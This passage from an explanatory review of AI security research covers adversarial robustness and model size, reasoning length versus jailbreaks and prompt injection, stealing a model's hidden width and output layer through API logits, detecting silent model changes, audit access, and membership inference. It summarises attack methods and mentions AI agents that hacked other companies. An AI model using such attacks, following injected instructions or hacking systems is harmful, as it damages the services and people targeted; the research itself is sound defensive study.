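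Larger models cope better with changes not designed to fool them, though an attacker looks for the changes that still do. *FLUKE* (2025) altered mathematics problems for three Llama models. Its measure of lost robustness to misspellings fell from 10% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 2% for the one with 70 billion, and stayed there at 405 billion. For negation, it fell only from 22% to 17%, and was 18% for the largest model. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) likewise found that larger models lost less accuracy when researchers split the text into unusual tokens, with most of the gain between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

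Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training on their classifiers, with new attacks in every round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round takes more. Their robustness also carried over better to slightly different attacks. The training attacks put the hostile tokens at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens were moved a little earlier, but no model reliably stayed robust when they were moved to the beginning.

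### More time to think

A developer can also spend more computation on each answer by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it replies. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

On tasks with a clear right answer, longer reasoning usually protected the model against attacks. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model answer "42" to an arithmetic problem. In another, a web page contained instructions to output a certain word. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero in most settings as the model reasoned for longer. But when the attacks were requests for harmful information, an automated attacker soon found wordings that did not clearly break the rules,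 and more reasoning did not help the model decide where the rules were vague.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. These averages come from only 20 successful attacks per level. But some attacks made the models reason less, and at most settings the answers with unusually long reasoning were more vulnerable than typical ones.

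*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens helped one of them, QwQ-32B, ignore about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. As in the OpenAI study, more reasoning did not clearly improve robustness to harmful requests.

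The benefit depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. When Wu and colleagues searched the reasoning itself for forbidden content, longer reasoning made every result worse. One model's score against prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. This is partly arithmetic. If each token has a probability p of giving something away, the chance that L tokens do so is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

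If each token independently has a 0.0001 probability of failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. One failure in the reasoning is enough for an attacker who wants a secret, but it may do no harm if the attacker wants an agent to send an email and the agent doesn't send it.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already robust, for example because they had been trained on attacked data. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), it is still unclear whether longer thinking helps a model resist manipulation or whether attacks steer the reasoning from the start.

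### Cost curves in place of a score

A success rate of 2% means little if the attacker can reach 50% by spending twice as much. Howe and colleagues therefore fix the success rate at 2% and ask how much computation A an attacker needs against a classifier whose developer has spent D on adversarial training. On their graphs, the results lie roughly on straight lines with logarithmic scales, which correspond to

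A = k × Dᵇ

The exponent b shows which side gains when both use more compute. With b = 1, doubling the developer's training compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. In the spam results, b was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up with a proportionally smaller increase in compute than the developer's. If b were 0.5, the developer would have to use four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs.

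The lines also moved in the defender's favour as the models grew. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at every size they tested, but that defenders could gain it if this shift continues. The lines hold only for the attacks used, and an attack that needed less compute would lower them. They also don't account for how often each side has to spend compute. A developer does adversarial training once, while the attacks in this study had to be optimised separately for each input. Extra reasoning, by contrast, uses the developer's compute on every request, including harmless ones.

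Attackers benefit from capability as well as computation. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 combinations of attacking and target models. The attacks' success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker, as in Kurakin and colleagues' tests.

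### What carries over from small models

The largest model trained from scratch in these poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Few researchers can afford to train a larger one, and the same expense keeps them from training comparison models for privacy tests.

The safest conclusion is that size alone is not a defence. Souly and colleagues found that 20 times more clean data gave no protection, and Howe and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better protected across a thousandfold range of sizes. The pattern for reasoning has also held up in different models, where Wu and colleagues found that reasoning helped on clear tasks but not on harmful requests.

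Exact poisoning thresholds transfer poorly between models and training sets. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B learned the German trait from about 500 poisoned examples, while another small model, with a smaller training set, needed a few thousand. Researchers need to test many model sizes, with repeated runs, before extrapolating a trend. A researcher who had compared only two Pythia models on spam might have concluded that larger models are easier to fool. The seemingly regular increase from 13.1% to 92.7% in Hu and colleagues' results comes from three model sizes with three runs each, and the runs for the middle size ranged from 24% to 84%.

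## What can outsiders establish about a closed model?

Most experiments on poisoning and model size used open models or models the researchers trained themselves. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to the leading commercial models, through a paid interface (API).

Without a closed model's weights, outsiders cannot compute gradients, study the model's internal activity or retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Without the training data, they cannot search for poisoned documents or easily test whether a given text was included. They also do not know which filters surround the model. Rando and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore have to analyse a whole system of unknown parts, so when an attack fails they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Outsiders also cannot keep a copy of the model, so a second laboratory has no fixed version to test.

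Even hidden text around a request can change the result. Many services put the current date into the model's standing instructions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) took 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on a small open model under one date and ran them again under others. A single plausible change of date caused up to 32% of the reproduced successes to fail, although the weights were the same. Plausible dates had no significant effect on how often models refused harmless prompts. Attacks seem more fragile than ordinary requests, so reports of attack results need to include the date.

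### When the model changes during a study

Suppose researchers find in March that a set of jailbreaks succeeds 40% of the time against a commercial model. In April the company retrains the model without announcing it, and the rate falls to 20%. In May the researchers add their own defence, measure 20%, and report that the defence halved the success rate, although it had no effect. They could have avoided this mistake by testing the model with and without the defence over the same few days. But a second group that repeats the test in June cannot check the original 40%, because the March model is no longer available.

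Something similar happened with Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted a standard set of about 100,000 prompts. The API had rated 21,744 of them toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. For one method of making models less toxic, published a few months earlier, the average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text. Many papers had copied older methods' scores from earlier publications, which made newer methods look better. On a public ranking of 37 models, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

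Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text with the date of scoring, and rescoring everything before any comparison. The same precaution makes sense for judge models behind commercial interfaces, but rescoring corrects only for changes in the scoring. If the model under attack has changed, the saved replies still show what happened, but nobody can repeat the attack on the original version.

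Companies also sell access to versions with a date in the name, which customers expect to stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that, on one such version of GPT-4o, an effect that averaged 1.18 on the paper's scale in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the version name were the same, and they consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. But the exact zeros could also have appeared because the format of the replies changed slightly and the researchers' software failed to read them, and only OpenAI could determine which happened.

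### Reading a model's width from its scores

Some properties of a closed model can be worked out from its outputs. Just before a language model predicts the next token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width. It multiplies this list, g, by a fixed matrix W to get one score for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W × g

The software then turns the scores z into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

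A toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows why. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose that three prompts give the hidden lists (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The scores are then:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also add a column that combines the first two, because each column comes from only two numbers. The table's rank, the number of independent columns, is 2, so an outsider who sees only the scores can conclude that the hidden width is 2.

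Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the rank rose with each new prompt and stopped at about 2,048. Rounding errors keep real columns from being exact combinations of one another, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the size of the components.

The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned all the scores. But OpenAI's and Google's let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features, the researchers could reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older models, ada and babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered W for both models, except for an unknown linear transformation. They also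 found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

Both companies then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, forbidding the use of the two features in the same request, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. A model's width roughly indicates its total size, but not how it was trained or which filters surround it. Attacks that extract memorised text are a different kind of measurement, and they reveal something about the training data.

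### Is this still the same model?

Outsiders can also test whether two interfaces serve the same model, without knowing what that model is. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and collect several replies to each. They define the similarity of two replies as the number of positions at which the replies have the same character or token, and compute

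D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If A and B are the same model, replies from different interfaces should be as similar to each other as replies from the same interface, and D should be close to zero. To see whether a measured D could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and checks how often the shuffled groups give a D at least as large.

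With about ten replies per prompt and 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as watermarking or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as if the provider had substituted another model. A difference does not mean that the replies are worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems.

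When a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta has, outsiders can use them as a reference. A closed model's weights are not published, so outsiders can compare its replies only with those from another interface or with its own earlier replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked unofficial resellers against the official interface. On two benchmarks, replies from one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed statistically from the official ones. A safety researcher who buys cheap access from such a reseller may be testing the wrong model.

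A dishonest provider can also make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers who substitute a cheaper model on randomly chosen requests, or who recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the advertised model. If only a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the expected D falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, because D is a squared distance. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts.

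*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough for constant monitoring. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

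They monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The 19 OpenAI services showed none. One of them, the dated GPT-4o version whose results reversed in 2026, was stable from June to December 2025. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not constantly altering its models behind fixed names, at least in 2025.

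Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Restricting them protects a model's width, but it also takes away the cheapest way to notice a change. A second method, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of the reply. It looks for inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to

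exp(z / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how random the replies are. At a tie, each token appears half the time. If a change to the model then moves the two scores apart by just 0.01, at T = 0.001 the odds become exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. A coin flip turns into a fixed answer, which a few requests are enough to show.

The researchers found such inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive services. They then monitored 53 services for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size, according to the provider's public record. The causes of the other seven are less certain, since the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

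Tests with harmless inputs can also miss the changes that matter most for robustness. If a company adds a filter that blocks only dangerous requests, the reply to "x" stays the same, even though every jailbreak may succeed less often. To detect such a change, attack researchers would also have to repeat a fixed set of known attacks, but they still could not tell whether a filter or the model had changed.

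### How much access does an audit need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that no amount of querying can replace a look inside. They distinguish these levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, attacks by hand or by search |
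| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those values |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of it | Gradients, study of internal activity, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, the company's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision |

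One argument for giving auditors more than query access is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Queries can only produce examples. If the auditor's classifiers cannot detect from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat them differently, though not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Fine-tuning can also reveal a dangerous ability that a model's refusals usually hide, and training records can help an auditor choose what to test.

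Casper and colleagues also argue that attacks are stronger when the attacker has access to the model's weights. This is true for image models, but Nasr and colleagues' trouble with gradient attacks suggests it is less clearly true for language models. The case for deeper access therefore depends more on letting outsiders fine-tune the model, study its internal activity and read the developer's documents than on helping them find better jailbreaks.

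*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit and noting that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss the filters that users encounter. The paper leaves open when stronger access is necessary, which probably depends on the claim being tested. Queries are enough to show that a service fails, but a company that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability should give somebody enough access to try to elicit it.

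Developers object that deeper access could lead to leaks, which would threaten safety and their competitive position. OpenAI gave the same two reasons for its secrecy about GPT-4. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Auditors could develop their programs on a mock version of the model, then run them on the company's servers without downloading the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and rules on conflicts of interest, both common in financial auditing, could limit what auditors pass on.

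Remote access is the hardest of these to make safe. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Carlini and colleagues recovered a layer from far less information. A company would need to review what each program returns, but this review would also give it a chance to obstruct the audit.

### Who can demand access in late 2026?

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, outside audits of the leading models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mostly black-box. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the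 EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, which on paper goes well beyond black-box access.

The Act's first enforcement test concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the case. Some argue that its research exemption applies to the companies' tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest before release, when an evaluation could still prevent harm. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies'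 replies and could open formal investigations that month. These replies are the companies' own accounts of their systems, so testing the models would be a further step.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. The proposal resembles Casper and colleagues' secure room, but it comes from the head of a company it would regulate. Its value would depend on whether the evaluators could fine-tune the models, read the training records and publish what they found.

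Even a thorough evaluation covers only the version the evaluators examined. Chauvin and colleagues note that regulators who later rely on it assume the company still serves the same model. To check this, the evaluators could record the model's replies to a secret set of inputs, including known attacks, and have an outsider send the same inputs again after release.

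## Can anyone tell whether a text was in the training data?

Authors and newspapers have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission, and they need evidence that the training data included it. Researchers who test models also need to know whether the training data included the test questions, because a model trained on them will score too well. A developer can search its own training data, but outsiders usually have only the finished model. Membership inference seems suited to this problem, and the likelihood ratio attack is one of its strongest forms.

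### How the likelihood ratio attack works

The first section outlined this attack, which Carlini and colleagues designed. For a text x, the steps are:

1. Collect a large pool of texts like those in the model's training data, including x.
2. Train many comparison models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them see x.
3. Measure each comparison model's loss on x.
4. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw x, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another to the losses of the rest, with μ₀ and σ₀.
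5. Measure the loss s of the model under attack, and divide the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second.

If h(s; μ, σ) is the height at s of a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, the result is

Λ = h(s; μ₁, σ₁) / h(s; μ₀, σ₀)

A value above 1 favours membership, and an attacker who wants fewer false positives sets a higher threshold. If the curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on the loss finds more members at the same false positive rate.

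Two invented texts show what the comparison models add.

| | Private letter | Nursery rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, models that saw the text | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| Mean loss, other models | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation, both groups | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss of the model under attack | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Λ | 20 | 1.0 |

Every model predicts the rhyme well, so its low loss is not evidence that it was in the training data. An attack that uses only the loss would still pick the rhyme over the letter, because the rhyme's loss is much lower. But the letter's loss is unusually low for a model that was not trained on it. If the attacker initially thought the letter was as likely to be in the training data as not, Λ = 20 raises that probability to about 95%.

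The same comparison models can be used to test every text in the pool, since each text is in about half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one model on CIFAR-10, so training 256 takes about a day on one machine. They also tested the attack on a small language model, trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the attack found 1.4% of the language model's members, compared with 8.4% on CIFAR-10.

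### Why it does not carry over

The obvious obstacle is cost, because the attack calls for dozens or hundreds of pretrained models.

Even with more money, it would be unclear what counts as a member. Suppose thirty websites carry the same news report with small changes. If a developer leaves out one copy, the model still learns from the other 29, and the two bell curves almost coincide. The attack is then inconclusive, which is correct for that copy but of little use to the newspaper. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "fuzzy membership".

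Researchers also lack a fair set of non-members for testing attacks. In the classical setting, they hold the whole dataset and split it at random before training. Web-scale training sets rarely come with such a split, and cleaning the data can spoil one that exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Pile, a public collection of text with a training part and a validation part. Some models were trained on a version in which the developers had removed duplicates from only the training part. Other researchers tried to repair the split by deleting validation texts that also occur in the training part. But a rare document whose two copies both fell into the validation part keeps both, while one whose two copies both fell into the training part keeps only one. The two parts therefore still differ, and on some of the repaired splits a simple word-counting program could tell them apart with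 an AUC of up to 0.86.

### Passing the test without looking at the model

Many researchers took a shortcut and used dates to separate texts in the training data (members) from texts outside it (non-members). WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The training data of a model built between those dates cannot include the later pages. But the two groups also differ in content, and a model from 2022 will assign lower probability to news from 2023 whether or not it trained on any particular older page.

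Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters using "blind" attacks, which never query a model. One looks for dates in the text and classifies it as a member of the training data if none is later than 2022. On WikiMIA it found 52.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack that queries a model had found 43.2%. A classifier that uses only which words occur in the text found 94.7%.

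Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined, five of which are shown in the table. The figures give the percentage of members found at the stated false positive rate, except for BookMIA, where they give the AUC times 100.

| Test set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Events before 2017 | Events after the start of 2023 | 5% false positives | 43.2 | 94.7 |
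| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books from 2023 or later | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site by February 2019 | Old books added later | 1% false positives | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| Preprints, all years | Before March 2023 | March 2023 | 1% false positives | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Preprints, two months | February 2023 | March 2023 | 1% false positives | 2.5 | 2.7 |

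The last three rows are less exact comparisons, because the original data were not public and Das and colleagues had to rebuild them.

Careful matching did not remove the problem. The Gutenberg books in both groups came from the same decades, but the website had changed the format of its preface, for example by changing a file ending from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the prefaces, the blind attack found 16.6% of members. Preprints from just one month apart also differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and the ICCV conference, which the  second term is connected with, had its submission deadline the same month.

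If a blind attack does well, these scores can't show whether the published attacks used any information from the models. Blind attacks do worse as the gap in time narrows, but so do the published attacks.

### Four thousand comparison models

Almost all attacks on large language models omit comparison models to save money. When these attacks fail on fair tests, the cause could be the missing comparison models or language models themselves. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the full likelihood ratio attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million texts, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

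Adding comparison models helped up to a point. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC was 0.594 with four comparison models and 0.678 with 64. Going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%, so Hayes and colleagues used 128 in the main experiments.

They first trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
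| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every size, but it was weak, with an AUC that never reached 0.7. If every text had two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 would mean that their centres lay about 0.7 standard deviations apart. In the example of the letter, the distance is 2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92.

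The attack's success does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results, because the larger models also got more data, and they have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. When they gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, the attack found more members in the larger models. Anyone claiming that large models leak more, or less, therefore has to say how the amount of training data changes with model size.

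Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its training data. When Hayes and colleagues instead made two passes over half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. They also trained the 140-million-parameter model repeatedly on about 524,000 texts. The AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13.

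These averages hide a weakness that Carlini and colleagues had warned about. At very low false positive rates, the attack found slightly fewer members after the second pass over the halved dataset than after the first, so the higher AUC would not have helped an attacker who needs to be almost certain.

The attack's result for a single text also varied between models. For each text, Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack on 64 models that had trained on it. On average, the attack identified the text as training data 54% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Detection therefore depended partly on chance in the training run. Long texts, texts with unusual words and texts that the model saw late in training were easier to detect. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. The model would not readily reproduce these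 texts; reproduction is a separate kind of leakage.

Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker the exact pool of texts and the training recipe, so an outsider with less information should do worse against the same models. The results may not hold for much larger models, or for texts that occur hundreds of times in the training data. Removing duplicates from C4 barely lowered the AUC, from 0.683 to 0.680, but it deleted only about 4% of the documents.

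### Fairer tests and the attacks of 2026

Wang and colleagues found an easy way to get fair non-members. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts used before and after any point in training are random samples from the same source. If the developer publishes the order of the data and a copy of the model from that point, the earlier texts can serve as members and the later ones as non-members. Wang and colleagues split the Pythia training data at step 97,000 of 143,000. Their blind attacks had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected for a fair split. They also tested six published attacks that don't train comparison models, and none scored significantly above 0.5 on any of five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could have missed a very weak effect, such as an AUC of 0.52.

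A larger benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), found attacks somewhat more successful. It tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. It matched members and non-members on vocabulary and length, and where possible on date and quality. It also searched the whole training set and rejected any non-member if at least a fifth of its 13-grams (sequences of 13 tokens) appeared there. A blind word-counting attack had an AUC of 0.50. The best average AUC for a real attack was 0.68, reached by one of the simplest methods, which compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text.

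The average combines different kinds of data. For the same simple method, the AUC was 0.59 on pretraining text and 0.78 on data from a later stage, which included a curated set of school mathematics problems. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text rather than the stage. They also built a version of the benchmark with mismatched members and non-members, and the AUCs of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. Even their fair version may retain a small bias because, for some sources, the members fell just above the developer's quality threshold and the non-members just below it. Counting words would not reveal every difference between them.

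Despite these warnings, researchers still used splits by date in 2026. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) evaluates its attack on the original WikiMIA. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) introduces an updated version for newer models, with members from 2015 and 2016 and non-members from March to September 2025. The gap between the groups is now more than eight years, up from six in the original, which should make a blind attack easier. *PDR* (2026) uses both WikiMIA and a benchmark whose members and non-members share a source, and notes that the shared source makes that benchmark harder. Only results on this kind of benchmark are evidence that an attack detects membership.

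Other attacks have been tested with better controls, but on fine-tuning data. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, ask a model four multiple-choice questions about each record and count the correct answers. They collected records newer than the models they tested, fine-tuned the models on half of them and kept the other half as non-members. This split is much fairer than one by date, and the average AUC was 0.873. But they trained the open models for 100 or 200 passes over at most 5,000 records. Hayes and colleagues got a near-perfect result with 13 passes over half a million texts, so the high score is unsurprising and does not show that the attack would work on pretraining data.

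*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise attacks fine-tuned models. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model, so the attacker doesn't need to train a separate model without the fine-tuning data. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on a few thousand patient records should therefore take membership inference seriously, even though the same attack may fail on the public model's pretraining data.

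### Letting chance choose the records

Comparison models show how a model would have behaved without a certain text. Random insertion replaces them with an experiment on a single model. Researchers prepare many texts of the same kind and randomly choose which ones to include in the model's training data. The texts left out show how the model responds to such material when it hasn't been trained on it.

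In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a family of open models this way. They prepared book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. Before inserting the texts, they removed 7,540 documents from the training data that matched one of them, so that the texts assigned zero copies are true non-members. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each has a twin trained without the insertions. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and did not harm the models' general abilities.

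A blind attack cannot work in such a design, because the number of copies does not depend on what a text says. If an attack separates the inserted texts from the others better than chance would explain, it must be using information from the model. Because the number of copies varies, researchers can also measure how often a text has to appear before an attack can detect it.

The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and they could forget texts that appeared only early in training. Adding more data therefore weakens a model's memorisation of a private record, although it did not weaken the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

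A developer can use random insertion to audit its own training without a second training run. The result applies only to texts like the inserted ones, so a developer worried about medical notes has to insert invented medical notes. A patient cannot use the result to find out whether their own record was in the training data.

### Can a membership test serve as evidence?

A court would want to know how often a test accuses a developer falsely. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders cannot find this out for an ordinary text x. The false positive rate is

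FPR = Pr[ the test flags x | the developer trained without x ]

The probability covers all the models that the developer might have produced without x. An outsider has one model, cannot afford to train others, and does not know the rest of the training data. The objection also applies to future attacks, however accurate they become. It does not apply in a laboratory, where researchers can retrain a model with and without x.

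Measuring how often the test flags other texts is not enough. If those texts are newer than the model, they differ from x in the ways that Das and colleagues identified. Using texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces this difference, but limits the test to texts published around that date. The developer may also have collected the newspaper's articles a year before the official cutoff, in which case the articles published just before the cutoff would not be in the training data either.

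Another proposal compares a published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because publication changes the rest of the training data. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because so many other pages mention Harry Potter.

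Zhang and colleagues' solution is to publish something that nobody will quote. A newspaper draws one identifier at random from a set of n meaningless strings and hides it in the code of its web pages. After a developer releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all n strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If it makes an accusation only when its own string is among the first k, then

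FPR ≤ k / n

Whatever the model, at most k strings can occupy the first k places. If the model never saw the newspaper's string, that string was drawn independently of the model, so the chance that it is among the first k is at most k/n. With 1,000 strings and k = 10, the newspaper would wrongly accuse a developer at most 1% of the time. By contrast, 287 of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most suspicious were not in the training data, in an experiment where the attacker had 128 comparison models.

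A publisher can also watermark its articles, using a secret random key to favour some words over others. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a test detected such a watermark when 5% of the training text carried it. One publisher's articles are unlikely to make up that much of a pretraining set, so watermarking seems more useful for detecting fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also accept long word-for-word output as evidence, if the text is too distinctive for the model to have produced it by chance.

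Hidden strings cannot help an author whose book is already on the web without one. The publisher must be able to show that it drew the strings at random and in advance, for example by depositing the list with a third party. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. A successful test would show that the developer trained on text containing the string, but not which articles it used. A failed test would show even less, since a model may learn little from a string that appears only once in its training data, and the developer's software may have removed the string but kept the article.

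## How should leakage of memorised text be measured?

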